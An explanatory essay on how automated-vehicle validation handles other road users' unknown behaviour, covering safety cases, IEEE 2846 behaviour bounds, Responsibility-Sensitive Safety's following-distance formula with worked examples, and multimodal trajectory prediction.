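# How automated-vehicle validation deals with road users whose behaviour is not known in advance

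## What has to be validated, and why other road users are the hard part

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated conditions. Waymo's driverless taxis use one. Validating an ADS means gathering evidence that it is safe enough for real roads, where it will meet drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Engineers can measure most of what the vehicle does, but much of the difficulty comes from being unable to measure what the driver of the next car is about to do.

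SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the usual vocabulary of the field, divides the whole driving task into steering, controlling speed, watching and classifying what is on the road, responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights and horn. The task doesn't include choosing the destination or route. SAE ranks automation from Level 0 to Level 5 and reserves the term automated driving system (ADS) for Levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the whole task. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system asks. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must reach a stable stop by itself if something fails.

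The stated conditions, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which the ADS is meant to operate, are called the operational design domain (ODD). One ODD might cover only traffic jams on motorways, another the centre of a single city. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, the manufacturer sets the boundaries of the ODD, and the vehicle must recognise them and bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches one. The manufacturer can therefore exclude conditions in which it cannot show safe driving, such as snow, but it cannot exclude other drivers unless the vehicle is confined to a closed site.

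### Verification, validation and the safety case

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether a system was built to its specification, from validation, which is checking whether it is safe and does its job in real use. Under NASA's guidance for systems engineers, verification requires objective proof that the system meets each "shall" statement in its requirements document, while validation concerns how the system performs in its intended environment.

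An ADS can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose a requirement says the vehicle must brake within half a second of another car entering its lane, and it does so in each of a thousand tests. If drivers on real streets often pull out so late that half a second is too slow, the vehicle still crashes, even though it meets its specification and nothing has malfunctioned. The European Commission distinguishes functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctions, from operational safety, which concerns hazards that arise when every component is working, such as a missed detection, fog, or a reasonably foreseeable error by another road user. Most hazards involving other drivers fall under operational safety.

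All driving carries some risk, so the accepted standard for safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. The EU regulation counts risk as unreasonable when it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service within the same ODD. No single test can show that a system meets this standard, so manufacturers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system meets it in its stated use. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) observes that manufacturers need such reasoning both before and after release, and that it comes under scrutiny again if someone sues.

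A safety case breaks one broad claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to check against evidence. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out how Waymo does this. It sorts hazards into architectural (from the system's design), behavioural (from how the system drives) and operational (arising while the service runs). A behavioural claim might be that the vehicle avoids cars emerging from side roads on streets with a 50 km/h limit. Simulations, track tests and road records would support it. But all of that evidence depends on an assumption about how late a driver will pull out, and if the assumption is wrong, any amount of careful testing can support a false claim.

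Another difficulty is that the company usually writes the safety case for its own product. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge the concern, which they take from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, that people tend to assemble safety cases after the fact from whatever looks favourable. They respond by publishing Waymo's method, which helps outsiders criticise the reasoning. But they describe their paper as a methods paper rather than a results paper, so readers cannot use it to judge whether Waymo's argument succeeds.

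### One scene, from sensing to control

Suppose a vehicle with an ADS is travelling along a street at 50 km/h, and 42 metres ahead a car is waiting at the line in a side road. The car may or may not pull out.

First, cameras, radar and usually lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) produce raw signals, which software turns into a list of objects. Here the list includes one stationary car at a certain position and angle. The prediction software then assigns probabilities to what each object might do next, for example 95% that the car stays put for the next three seconds and 5% that it pulls out. The planning software compares possible actions, such as holding speed, easing off or moving towards the centre of the road, and uses those probabilities to choose one. The control software turns that choice into commands for the steering, motor and brakes. This chain repeats many times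 a second, so a small movement of the waiting car's front wheels can change the plan almost at once.

The vehicle has little time to respond. At 50 km/h it covers about 13.9 metres a second and will reach the side road in three seconds. If the system takes half a second to register that the other car has moved and to apply the brakes, the vehicle travels 7 metres before it starts to slow. Moderate braking at 4 m/s², the maximum the European Commission says a vehicle should aim for when it brings itself to a precautionary stop, then takes another 24 metres, for a total of 31. Hard braking at 8 m/s², roughly what a dry road allows, takes 12 metres instead, for a total of 19.

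| Distance to the side road when the other car moves | What the vehicle can still do |
|---|---|
| 42 to 31 metres (the first 0.8 seconds) | Stop with moderate braking |
| 31 to 19 metres (the next 0.9 seconds) | Stop only by braking harder |
| Under 19 metres (the last 1.4 seconds) | Not stop in time; swerve, or hit the car at reduced speed |

Speed, delay and grip determine every distance in the table, and engineers can measure all three. The 5% is different because it summarises what another driver will do, and the planner's choice depends on it. If the vehicle braked hard for every waiting car, it would make little progress and the traffic behind would run into it, but if it never slowed for one, it would eventually encounter a driver who pulls out when it is 15 metres away.

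The predicted probability is also hard to check. If the sensing software reports a car in the side road, an engineer can check the recording. But if the prediction software gives a 5% chance that the driver will pull out, and the driver waits, the recording does not show whether the right figure was 5%, 1% or 30%. Engineers can distinguish these only by looking at many similar cases, and they must decide which cases count as similar.

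### Why a brake can have a specification and a driver cannot

An engineer can specify that a brake must stop a car of a given mass from a given speed within a given distance, on dry and wet roads, with hot and cold discs. The conditions that matter are few and measurable, and a brake that passes once will pass again unless something has worn. *From the Lab to the Street*, a 2017 paper on how to speed up the testing of automated vehicles, gives the similar example of rollover risk, which testers score by running a few well-defined steering manoeuvres and taking account of the vehicle's shape and weight distribution. It argues that such a fixed table of tests no longer works once the vehicle has to handle the unpredictable actions of other drivers.

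Those drivers are hard to deal with because their policies are unknown. A policy is the rule an agent uses to decide what to do based on what it sees. For the driver in the side road, it might be "go if the gap is longer than four seconds". Nobody wrote this rule down, the driver probably couldn't state it, and no sensor can detect it. A bold driver who accepts a gap of two and a half seconds and a careful one who wants six look the same while they wait at the line. With the vehicle three seconds away, only the bold driver will pull out in front of it.

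Road users' behaviour differs from person to person, and one driver's behaviour changes with hurry, fatigue or a child crying in the back seat. It also differs between places, because drivers learn from each other what counts as pushing in. Evidence from one city is therefore weaker when applied to another, even where the road layouts match. Regulators have recognised this unevenly. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that the EU regulation ties the criteria for acceptable risk to the particular operational design domain (ODD), whereas UN Regulation 157, an earlier set of rules for automated lane keeping, does not.

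A road user's policy also responds to the vehicle, which makes testing even harder. Suppose that the waiting driver wants a gap of four seconds. When the vehicle is 42 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h, the gap is three seconds and the driver stays put. If the vehicle's makers give it a more cautious style, so that it passes the same point at 30 km/h, the gap is five seconds and the driver goes. The slower speed has led the driver to move into the vehicle's path, which is the kind of event the cautious style was meant to guard against, although at 30 km/h the vehicle can stop comfortably and no harm follows. Rewriting the planning software does not change a brake's stopping distance, but it may change how other drivers behave, and then some of the evidence that the engineers collected earlier describes a situation that no longer occurs.

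Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, propose separating the most complex driving functions from simpler safety functions, so that simple software, which engineers can certify by established methods, monitors the complex software. This is sensible and reduces the amount of software that has to be trustworthy. It helps less with the driver at the side road, because the monitor also needs a figure for how late a driver may pull out, and engineers cannot get that figure by certifying the code.

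Driving a large number of miles is not enough to validate an automated vehicle. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) reports that US drivers have a fatal crash only about once in a hundred million miles, so a test fleet would have to drive very far to measure its own rate. After each software update, the miles already recorded belong to an older version. Random driving also doesn't establish which situations the vehicle has met, and *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes the same objection to simulated miles, however many there are.

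These difficulties have already changed what regulators ask for. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's representative presented the draft UN rules on ADS in March 2026 and explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

### Indifferent, cooperative and adversarial agents

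Hidden policies are not all equally dangerous, and it matters a great deal what the other party wants.

An indifferent agent pursues its own goals and has no stake in whether the ADS succeeds. Examples are a child running after a ball, a dog, and a driver looking at a phone. A cooperative agent adjusts its behaviour so that both parties can proceed safely. For example, a driver on a side road may see the vehicle coming and wait, or may pull out a little late and then accelerate briskly to make room. Most traffic depends on this kind of cooperation, and so does an ADS, since nobody could merge onto a busy motorway if other drivers never slowed down. An adversarial agent gains from the system's failure and deliberately acts to cause it.

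Road validation assumes that other agents are indifferent or cooperative. Regulators seldom state this assumption, but it shows in their definitions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal in the UN discussions that would define "other road user" to include both people who use the road on purpose and know its rules, and children and animals, who cannot be expected to respond predictably. The safety case would have to address both groups. A driver who knows the rules and wants the vehicle to crash would fall into the first group, with no distinction from ordinary drivers. The summary makes special allowance only for the lower predictability of children and animals, and does not mention hostile intent. The EU regulation requires protection against unauthorised access to the ADS, under separate UN rules on cyber security, but this covers someone who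 breaks into the system, not someone who drives in front of the vehicle. The regulation's definition of operational safety mentions foreseeable "misuse" by other road users, which could include pranks, but it would be a stretch to read a determined attacker into it.

The same assumption can affect safety calculations. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) compares the injury rates of an ADS with those of human drivers, excluding collisions that other road users cause by misconduct and that the system cannot prevent. This is a fair way to judge the vehicle's own driving in ordinary traffic, although "cannot prevent" is ambiguous, because a system with better predictions might have slowed down earlier. If another road user is an adversary, the excluded collisions could be the ones that matter.

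The table above shows that the vehicle can no longer stop in time once it is within 19 metres of the side road. Indifferent and cooperative drivers sometimes pull out in that last stretch by mistake, and traffic records give some idea of how often. If it happens once in a hundred thousand encounters, for example, engineers can put that figure into the safety case and argue about whether it is low enough. An adversarial driver waits until the vehicle is within 19 metres and then pulls out on purpose. That driver chooses how often this happens, so engineers can't estimate the rate from past traffic.

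### The order of the work

Validation begins with deciding what to assume about other road users, because every later test depends on those assumptions. Engineers then build software that predicts several possible futures for each road user, and they have to check whether good predictions lead to safe driving, which is not obvious. Next, the vehicle has to plan its movements among people who react to it. Radio messages can replace some of this prediction if, for example, a car on a side road announces that it is about to pull out and the announcement is true. Testers can then test the whole system with constructed scenarios and simulated drivers, and an authority can compare the results with human driving and decide on approval. Later, crash investigations and fleet monitoring tend to reveal which of the early assumptions were wrong.

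All of this assumes that nobody is trying to make the vehicle fail. People who obstruct driverless cars on purpose already weaken that assumption slightly, though they mostly mean no harm, and in armed conflict it no longer holds. A self-driving military vehicle needs the same chain from sensing to control and also faces others with hidden policies, so the methods of road validation seem applicable to it. Comparing the two settings can show which of those methods rest on physics, and would carry over, and which have worked only because other road users also want to avoid a crash.

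## Stating what other road users may be assumed to do

Before engineers can test how a vehicle handles another road user, such as a driver waiting in a side road, they have to write down what that person might do. They can't allow for everything physically possible. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway, with nowhere to go if one of them swerves into it. The only sure way to prevent such a crash is not to drive at all. Engineers therefore set bounds on behaviour, such as a top speed for a pedestrian or a maximum rate of braking for the car ahead. The vehicle must be able to cope with anything within these bounds, which counts as reasonably foreseeable, but the safety model makes no provision for behaviour outside them.

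### What IEEE 2846 requires and what it leaves open

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes the main standard on these bounds, IEEE 2846-2022. It applies to "safety-related models", which are any equations or rules that represent safe driving, whether they run in the vehicle or in a tool that checks its software. In an overview from January 2022, when members were still voting on the draft, IEEE (2022) defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

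Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "credible". A literature review that accompanies the standard collects measured pedestrian speeds. One study of jaywalkers found an average of 1.8 m/s and a maximum of 4.6 m/s, while another source gives a maximum of 12.4 m/s, roughly the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record. A pedestrian could technically run that fast, but a vehicle that allowed for it at every kerb would hardly move.

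The standard describes seven common situations and lists, for each, the quantities that a model must bound. The overview gives these examples:

| Situation | What the model must put a limit on |
|---|---|
| Driving behind another road user | How hard the one ahead may brake |
| Driving beside another road user | How fast it may move or accelerate sideways; its response time |
| Driving between two others | How hard the one behind may accelerate and how weakly it may brake; its response time |
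| A pedestrian or cyclist crossing | Their speed, how quickly they may turn, and their response time |
| An oncoming road user | How hard it may accelerate, how weakly it may brake, and how far it may wander in its lane |
| A junction with everyone in view | How hard or weakly others may brake, how quickly they may turn, and their response time |
| A junction with hidden road users | Braking and turning, as above, plus acceleration forwards and sideways |

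Whether a limit is a maximum or a minimum depends on which extreme of behaviour is dangerous. The limit on braking is a maximum for a car ahead, which is dangerous if it brakes too hard, and a minimum for a car behind, which is dangerous if it brakes too little.

The standard doesn't fix the values. A model must contain a maximum for the lead car's braking, but the manufacturer decides whether it is 6 m/s² or 8 m/s². According to the scope statement on the working group's page, IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard also excludes perception and prediction errors and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The overview nevertheless presents it as the only standard that offers a framework for acceptable risk, which seems generous given that it sets no values. When the overview appeared, IEEE could cite only two relevant figures from regulation. Germany let manufacturers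 assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², and the UN rules on automated lane keeping treated any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

There is good reason to leave the values open, since grip, traffic and local habits differ. But companies then choose the values, and more cautious ones make their vehicles slower and less attractive. The same companies dominate the working group. IEEE (2026) lists eight voting members, all businesses, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, while regulators occasionally attend as observers. The companies' presence is useful because they have most of the data, but no voting member has stricter values as its main interest.

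The group has since extended the standard with an amendment, 2846a, which IEEE approved in 2025 and released in May 2026. It adds more types of road user and, according to IEEE, situations involving lane changes. A recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, covers how to choose the numbers that the standard doesn't give. As IEEE (2025) describes it, engineers first identify which of the standard's situations applies, then choose values to suit the context and update them as the scene changes. A waiting car whose wheels start to turn might therefore get a different bound from one whose driver is looking at a phone. Finally, the engineers run the safety model with those values and compare its output with their performance objectives.

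Judging assumptions by whether the vehicle then drives acceptably is sensible, but it could become circular, because a team that does this will tend to settle on assumptions that let the vehicle drive smoothly. The team also needs separate evidence of what people on the road do.

### Taking the bounds from recorded traffic

Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, looked for that evidence in almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany. The video showed 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Their program treated each car in turn as the automated one and searched for moments that matched four situations adapted from the standard. It recorded how the other road users moved and took the most extreme value of each quantity as the bound.

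The results show how hard this is. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was only 2.0 m/s². Most cars can brake about four times as hard on a dry road, so it seems that nobody on the campus had to brake in an emergency during those three hours. The highest acceleration among 1,464 pedestrian crossings, by contrast, was implausibly high at 6.45 m/s². That is more than twice the 3.09 m/s² that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite for the sprinter Usain Bolt, and is probably an error in tracking the video. For a car following behind, the smallest braking was 0.0001 m/s². A planner using this figure could not count on the driver behind to brake at all.

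Some of the samples are also tiny, as Certad and colleagues acknowledge. The bound for a pedestrian walking ahead of the car, for example, is based on three cases. More video would help, but the maximum of a sample tends to rise as the sample grows, so the bound would keep changing. To get a stable number, engineers first have to decide how rare an event they are willing to ignore, such as braking that a driver does once in 10,000 hours, and then estimate the value for that rate.

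The vehicle can also adjust the bounds as it drives. *SafeCast* (2025), a method for predicting other vehicles' movements, estimates their limits on acceleration and braking from their recent trajectories instead of using fixed values. This should distinguish wet roads from dry ones, and aggressive drivers from placid ones. But it has the same weakness as the campus video, because we can't learn much from ten seconds of calm driving about how hard the driver would brake if a dog ran into the road.

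### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known model built on such bounds is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and automated driving systems. They started from the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and tried to express it in mathematics that a computer can check. RSS has five rules:

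1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Leave other cars enough room when you move into their lane.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if someone fails to yield it.
4. Take extra care where your view is blocked.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

Under the third rule, for example, a green light does not entitle a vehicle to drive into a car stuck in the junction.

For the first rule, the model calculates how much distance a following car needs if the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The follower takes a moment to respond and may even be speeding up during that moment. The minimum safe distance d, measured from bumper to bumper, is:

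d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

If the result is negative, d is zero. The symbols have these meanings, with values for an example in which both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h):

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Speed of the following car | 20 m/s |
| u | Speed of the lead car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time before the follower brakes | 0.5 s |
| a | Hardest acceleration by the follower during that time | 3 m/s² |
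| b | Least braking by the follower afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| B | Hardest braking by the lead car | 8 or 6 m/s² |

The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the lead car's braking distance.

Under RSS, a gap smaller than d is dangerous and requires a "proper response". During the response time, the follower may do anything except accelerate harder than a. It must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe or it has stopped, and once stopped it may not set off until the gap is safe. Similarly, two cars drifting sideways towards each other must both cancel their drift after the response time. If two cars meet head-on in one lane, both must brake, and the one on the wrong side must brake harder.

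The proof that this works goes step by step through time. The car sets off only when the gap is safe. Whenever the gap later becomes unsafe, the proper response either restores it or stops the car without a collision. The same argument applies to each later dangerous moment, so a collision never happens. The vehicle can also work out its response to each surrounding car separately and obey the strictest limit, which requires little computation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the front-to-back part of the model with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

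Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that the safety guarantee is a conditional theorem, which holds if other road users also keep to their duties. If everybody does, there are no collisions, a result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia". If only the automated vehicle does, it will not run into a lead car that brakes no harder than the assumed limit, but other drivers can still run into it. The basic proof also assumes that the measured positions and speeds are correct.

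Hasuo adds that engineers have to write and prove a rule for each of a great many types of situation. He therefore favours using RSS as the simple monitor in an arrangement like the one Koopman and Wagner recommended, so that it takes over from the complex software and brakes when the vehicle is about to get closer than the safe distance. Even an incomplete set of rules can then be useful, although the vehicle depends on the complex software alone in situations without a rule.

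### What changes when one number changes

In the example, the follower covers 10.4 metres during its response time and 57.8 metres while braking, for a total of 68.2 metres. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is about 43 metres. If engineers assume it brakes at no more than 6 m/s², it takes 33.3 metres to stop and the safe distance falls to about 35 metres.

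Suppose they choose 6 m/s², the vehicle follows at 35 metres, and the lead car then brakes at 8 m/s². The lead car stops after 25 metres, so the vehicle has 60 metres in which to stop but needs 68. If it keeps braking at 4 m/s², it hits the stationary car at about 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. To stop in time, it must brake at about 4.7 m/s², roughly a sixth harder than planned. The table gives the braking it would need in this and other cases.

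| What the lead car does | Braking needed from 35 m behind | Braking needed from 43 m behind |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 6 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| Brakes at 8 m/s² | 4.7 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |
| Brakes at 10 m/s² | 5.2 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² |
| Stops dead against an obstacle | 9.4 m/s² | 7.1 m/s² |

On a dry road, the follower can survive the wrong assumption about the lead car because it can brake much harder than 4 m/s². RSS allows this, since b is only the minimum braking required. The formula also assumes that the follower accelerates during the response time. If it holds its speed instead, it needs exactly 60 metres and stops just short of the other car, even at 4 m/s². But if the road is icy and the brakes can deliver only 4 m/s², a follower that was speeding up will crash. If the lead car hits something and stops dead, a vehicle 35 metres behind would need to brake harder than the roughly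 8 m/s² that a dry road allows, while one 43 metres behind could still stop. Ordinary drivers seldom break the assumed limits and don't mean to, but an armed opponent could do so deliberately.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a company shouldn't choose these values alone, and argue that regulators should set them because they determine what every driver may assume about every other. Regulators have mostly not done so. The UN lane-keeping rules, for example, compare the vehicle with a competent and careful human driver. The safe distance also depends on what a company assumes about its own vehicle. Hasuo quotes a set of values from an earlier study that also assumes braking of 8 m/s² by the lead car, but uses a response time of 0.3 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s² for the following car. These values reduce the safe distance in the example from 43 metres to 34. A company could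 therefore adopt a strict assumption about other drivers and still follow closely by making optimistic assumptions about its own vehicle.

Human rules of thumb give different following distances, so they don't determine which assumptions RSS should use. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) chose its RSS values to match the German custom of keeping half the speedometer reading in metres, which is 36 metres at 72 km/h. At the same speed, the two-second rule, which Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* uses to introduce the formula, gives 40 metres. The American three-second rule gives 60, and *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that drivers fall short of it by about 10% on average. RSS can reproduce any of these distances with suitable inputs. Proving that a distance follows from the assumptions doesn't show that the assumptions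 are right.

### Caution that holds up traffic

Choosing the most pessimistic values would reduce road capacity and could leave vehicles unable to move. If the lead car's braking is assumed to have no limit, the vehicle has to treat every car ahead as if it were already stationary, and the safe distance in the example becomes 68 metres. A lane full of such vehicles, each 4.5 metres long, would carry about 1,000 an hour, compared with 1,500 at a safe distance of 43 metres and 1,800 at 35. In practice, other drivers would also keep moving into the gaps. A vehicle that assumes the worst about everyone may also freeze, meaning that it stands still because every path looks unsafe.

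Defenders of RSS see this as a reason to have bounds. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that human drivers don't expect the car ahead to brake like a racing car, and that a vehicle that expected this would be safe but not very useful. *Vision Zero* (2019), another paper on RSS, responds to worries about traffic flow by letting engineers replace the fixed braking rate with other braking patterns, including one that builds up smoothly, while keeping the proof.

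No single set of values suits all conditions. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) calculated safe following distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, supported the work. The safe distance was about 40 metres in ordinary dry conditions. It rose to 727 metres when the follower was on ice and the lead car was on a surface with excellent grip, and fell to 1.4 metres when the follower had strong brakes and the lead car could hardly brake. A 727-metre gap would be impractical in dry conditions, and a 40-metre gap would be too short on ice.

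Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into many small ones, such as flat dry road or steep icy hill, each with its own bounds and its own proof. The vehicle would switch between them as conditions change. This keeps the proofs intact, but the uncertainty now lies in whether the vehicle has recognised the conditions correctly. If the system has classed a road as dry, the icy-road proof does not help a driver who reaches a patch of black ice. This still seems the most workable of the proposals, because engineers can test whether a vehicle recognises ice more easily than they can find one following distance for all weathers.

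The same authors found a gap in the original formula. It compares only where the two cars stop, which is enough only if the follower brakes less hard than the lead car. If the follower brakes harder, it can hit the lead car while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is further back. With the 2.0 m/s² that Certad and colleagues measured on campus as the lead car's hardest braking, and the other values from the example, the original formula gives a safe distance of zero and the corrected version gives 2.2 metres. That is still far too close if the lead car can brake at 8 m/s², so the correction does not make up for a wrong bound on the lead car's braking.

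### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if they failed to make the proper response. Critics soon objected that this protects manufacturers from liability more than it protects people from injury. Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and a co-author of the model, replied that this was a misunderstanding. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Shashua (2017) points out that a vehicle with right of way still must not cause a collision, and that it may cross a solid line to avoid one. He also reports that RSS could assign responsibility sensibly in all 37 crash types in a US government study, which covered 99.4% of about six million crashes.

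His reply addresses the simplest form of the objection, in which the vehicle hits someone because the law is on its side. Rule five forbids that. But the rule applies only once a dangerous situation has arisen and the other driver has failed to respond properly. It doesn't stop a vehicle from driving in a way that creates more of these situations. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman gives the example of a robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly or harder than people do, so that drivers keep hitting it from behind. It could have twice the crash rate of human drivers without ever being at fault. RSS limits how hard a lead car may brake, but if the limit is 8 m/s², a vehicle may brake that hard for a plastic bag, and the driver behind is at fault for any collision. Sorting past crashes by fault, as Mobileye did, can't reveal this problem because it doesn't measure how many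 crashes there would be.

In some crashes there is nobody to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary one, leaving the automated vehicle behind it no time to stop. The automated vehicle followed the rules, and the car that broke them wasn't in the collision. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) raises the opposite problem, that a driver who departs from the proper response in a way that helps others may still be blamed.

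Koopman would count all harm per mile and report blame separately. This seems right, and it is a reason not to treat compliance with RSS as sufficient evidence of safety, though not necessarily an objection to using RSS to calculate following distances.

### Pedestrians and people out of sight

The weakest assumptions in RSS concern people on foot. For someone standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², which gives a safety margin of 50 centimetres around the person. This margin is enough only if a pedestrian who steps towards the car notices it and stops within half a metre. Many adults would, but a child running after a ball would not. At 4.6 m/s, the speed researchers measured for a jaywalker, the child would cover 50 centimetres in about a tenth of a second.

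The model requires even less of the vehicle where the vehicle has priority. If a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing with a red light, the vehicle may drive past at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the vehicle is too close to stop, the vehicle isn't responsible. Under RSS, the vehicle may similarly assume that a child hidden behind a parked car won't run out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require caution only about hidden road users whose speed would be reasonable, and they classify a sudden dash from behind a parked car as unreasonable. Such a dash is surely foreseeable under the IEEE definition, however, since it is technically possible and happens at a measurable rate.

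The defence of such assumptions is again that the alternative is worse. Koopman, Osyk and Weast say that if vehicles treated every parked car as hiding a child about to jump out, there would be gridlock all day. They want automated vehicles to pay attention to context, as human drivers do. A vehicle could keep to the normal speed on an empty street at night, slow down when children are about, and drop to a very low speed when a ball rolls into the road.

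This is better than a fixed assumption, but someone must still decide how likely it must be that a child will appear before the vehicle slows down, and how much it should slow. People are unlikely to accept the manufacturer's answer just because the company wrote it down in advance. After a Waymo vehicle hit and injured a child in early 2026, Koopman warned in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the public would have little sympathy for a company that blamed the child, or the parent who had dropped the child off.

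## Predicting several possible futures for each road user

A safety model sets bounds on what other road users may do but does not estimate what they will probably do. A model may allow for a car ahead braking at 8 m/s², although most drivers rarely brake that hard. The planning software also needs probabilities to choose between holding speed and slowing down. It gets them from the behaviour predictor, which produces several possible futures for each nearby road user.

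### From tracks to trajectories

*Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) describes the usual inputs to a predictor. For each object that the sensing software has detected, the predictor receives a track, a record of the object's position, heading and speed over the last few seconds, typically with ten readings a second. It also receives a detailed map showing each lane's edges, the lanes it leads into, and the pedestrian crossings. Some systems add the state of the traffic lights.

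A neural network called an encoder turns every track and every piece of the map into a list of numbers. It then uses a technique called attention to update each list based on the others, giving more weight to the most relevant ones. After several rounds, the numbers for a car in a side road reflect that it is slowing, that its lane joins the main road, and that another vehicle is approaching. A second network, the decoder, turns these numbers into a fixed number of trajectories, usually six. Each trajectory is a series of future positions and has its own probability. It represents one mode, or distinct possible future, such as turning or going straight.

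Some earlier, simpler predictors projected a car's current speed and direction forward, which works only over short periods. Others chose from a list of manoeuvres that engineers had written by hand. Around 2020, many researchers drew the scene as an overhead picture and applied image-recognition networks to it, but this took a lot of computation and left out anyone beyond the edge of the picture. Most leading predictors now use the coordinates of objects in the scene directly.

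### Why one trajectory is not enough

Suppose a car reaches a T-junction where half of all drivers turn left and half turn right. Four seconds later, it will be either 20 metres to the left or 20 metres to the right. Engineers often train a prediction network to minimise squared error. If the network can output only one position and predicts "left", it is exactly right half the time and 40 metres off the other half, so its average squared error is 800. If it predicts the midpoint, it is always 20 metres off, and the average is only 400. Training therefore pushes the network towards the midpoint, which means predicting that the car will drive straight ahead into the wall opposite the junction. No driver takes that path, and a planner that relied on it would treat both side streets as clear.

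A network with six outputs can predict one trajectory along each street. But each recording contains only one future, so no recording shows both a left turn and a right turn from the same moment. The common remedy is "winner takes all" training, which corrects only the predicted trajectory that came closest to what happened. Different outputs then tend to specialise in different manoeuvres. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mode-as-Sequence* that the other outputs get little training, several often end up as near copies of each other, and their probabilities become unreliable.

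The ModeSeq method predicts possible trajectories one after another, so that each can avoid repeating the earlier ones. In training, it adjusts the first trajectory that is close enough to the one the road user actually took, instead of the closest. This change in training lowered the miss rate, the share of cases in which all six trajectories were too far off, from 15.0% to 14.6%, but raised the typical endpoint error of the best trajectory from 1.15 to 1.19 metres. Both differences are small, but they show that covering more possibilities can reduce precision.

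### One merge, three kinds of prediction

Marginal prediction forecasts each road user alone, joint prediction forecasts them together, and conditional prediction forecasts the others on the assumption that the automated vehicle follows a particular plan. The three methods can produce very different forecasts when road users are trying to use the same gap in traffic.

Suppose an automated vehicle on a slip road is level with a car in the nearest motorway lane. Usually the vehicle merges ahead and the car slows, or the car keeps its speed and the vehicle merges behind. Occasionally neither gives way, or both do. The middle column below shows the probabilities a joint predictor might assign to these four outcomes. Overall, the vehicle merges ahead 60% of the time and the car slows 60% of the time. The last column shows the result of multiplying these marginal probabilities as if the two choices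 were independent.

| Outcome | Joint prediction | Marginals multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle merges ahead, car slows | 55% | 36% |
| Vehicle merges ahead, car keeps its speed | 5% | 24% |
| Vehicle merges behind, car slows | 5% | 24% |
| Vehicle merges behind, car keeps its speed | 35% | 16% |

If the vehicle is considering merging ahead of the car, it needs to know how likely the car is to keep its speed. The marginal probability is 40%, regardless of what the vehicle does. The conditional probability, given that the vehicle merges, is 5 out of 60, or about 8%. A planner that used the marginal figure would probably give up on the merge. Yao points out that, in general, a vehicle becomes too cautious when prediction is finished before planning starts, because its own plan changes what others are likely to do.

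However, the 8% comes from recorded merges, and drivers often merge ahead because they have seen the other car start to slow. A vehicle that merges whether or not the other car slows can't count on the same cooperation, so the figure may not apply to it. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, similarly object that joint models assume idealised cooperation and become unreliable when someone makes an unexpected manoeuvre. They predict the automated vehicle's path separately and base their predictions for everyone else on it.

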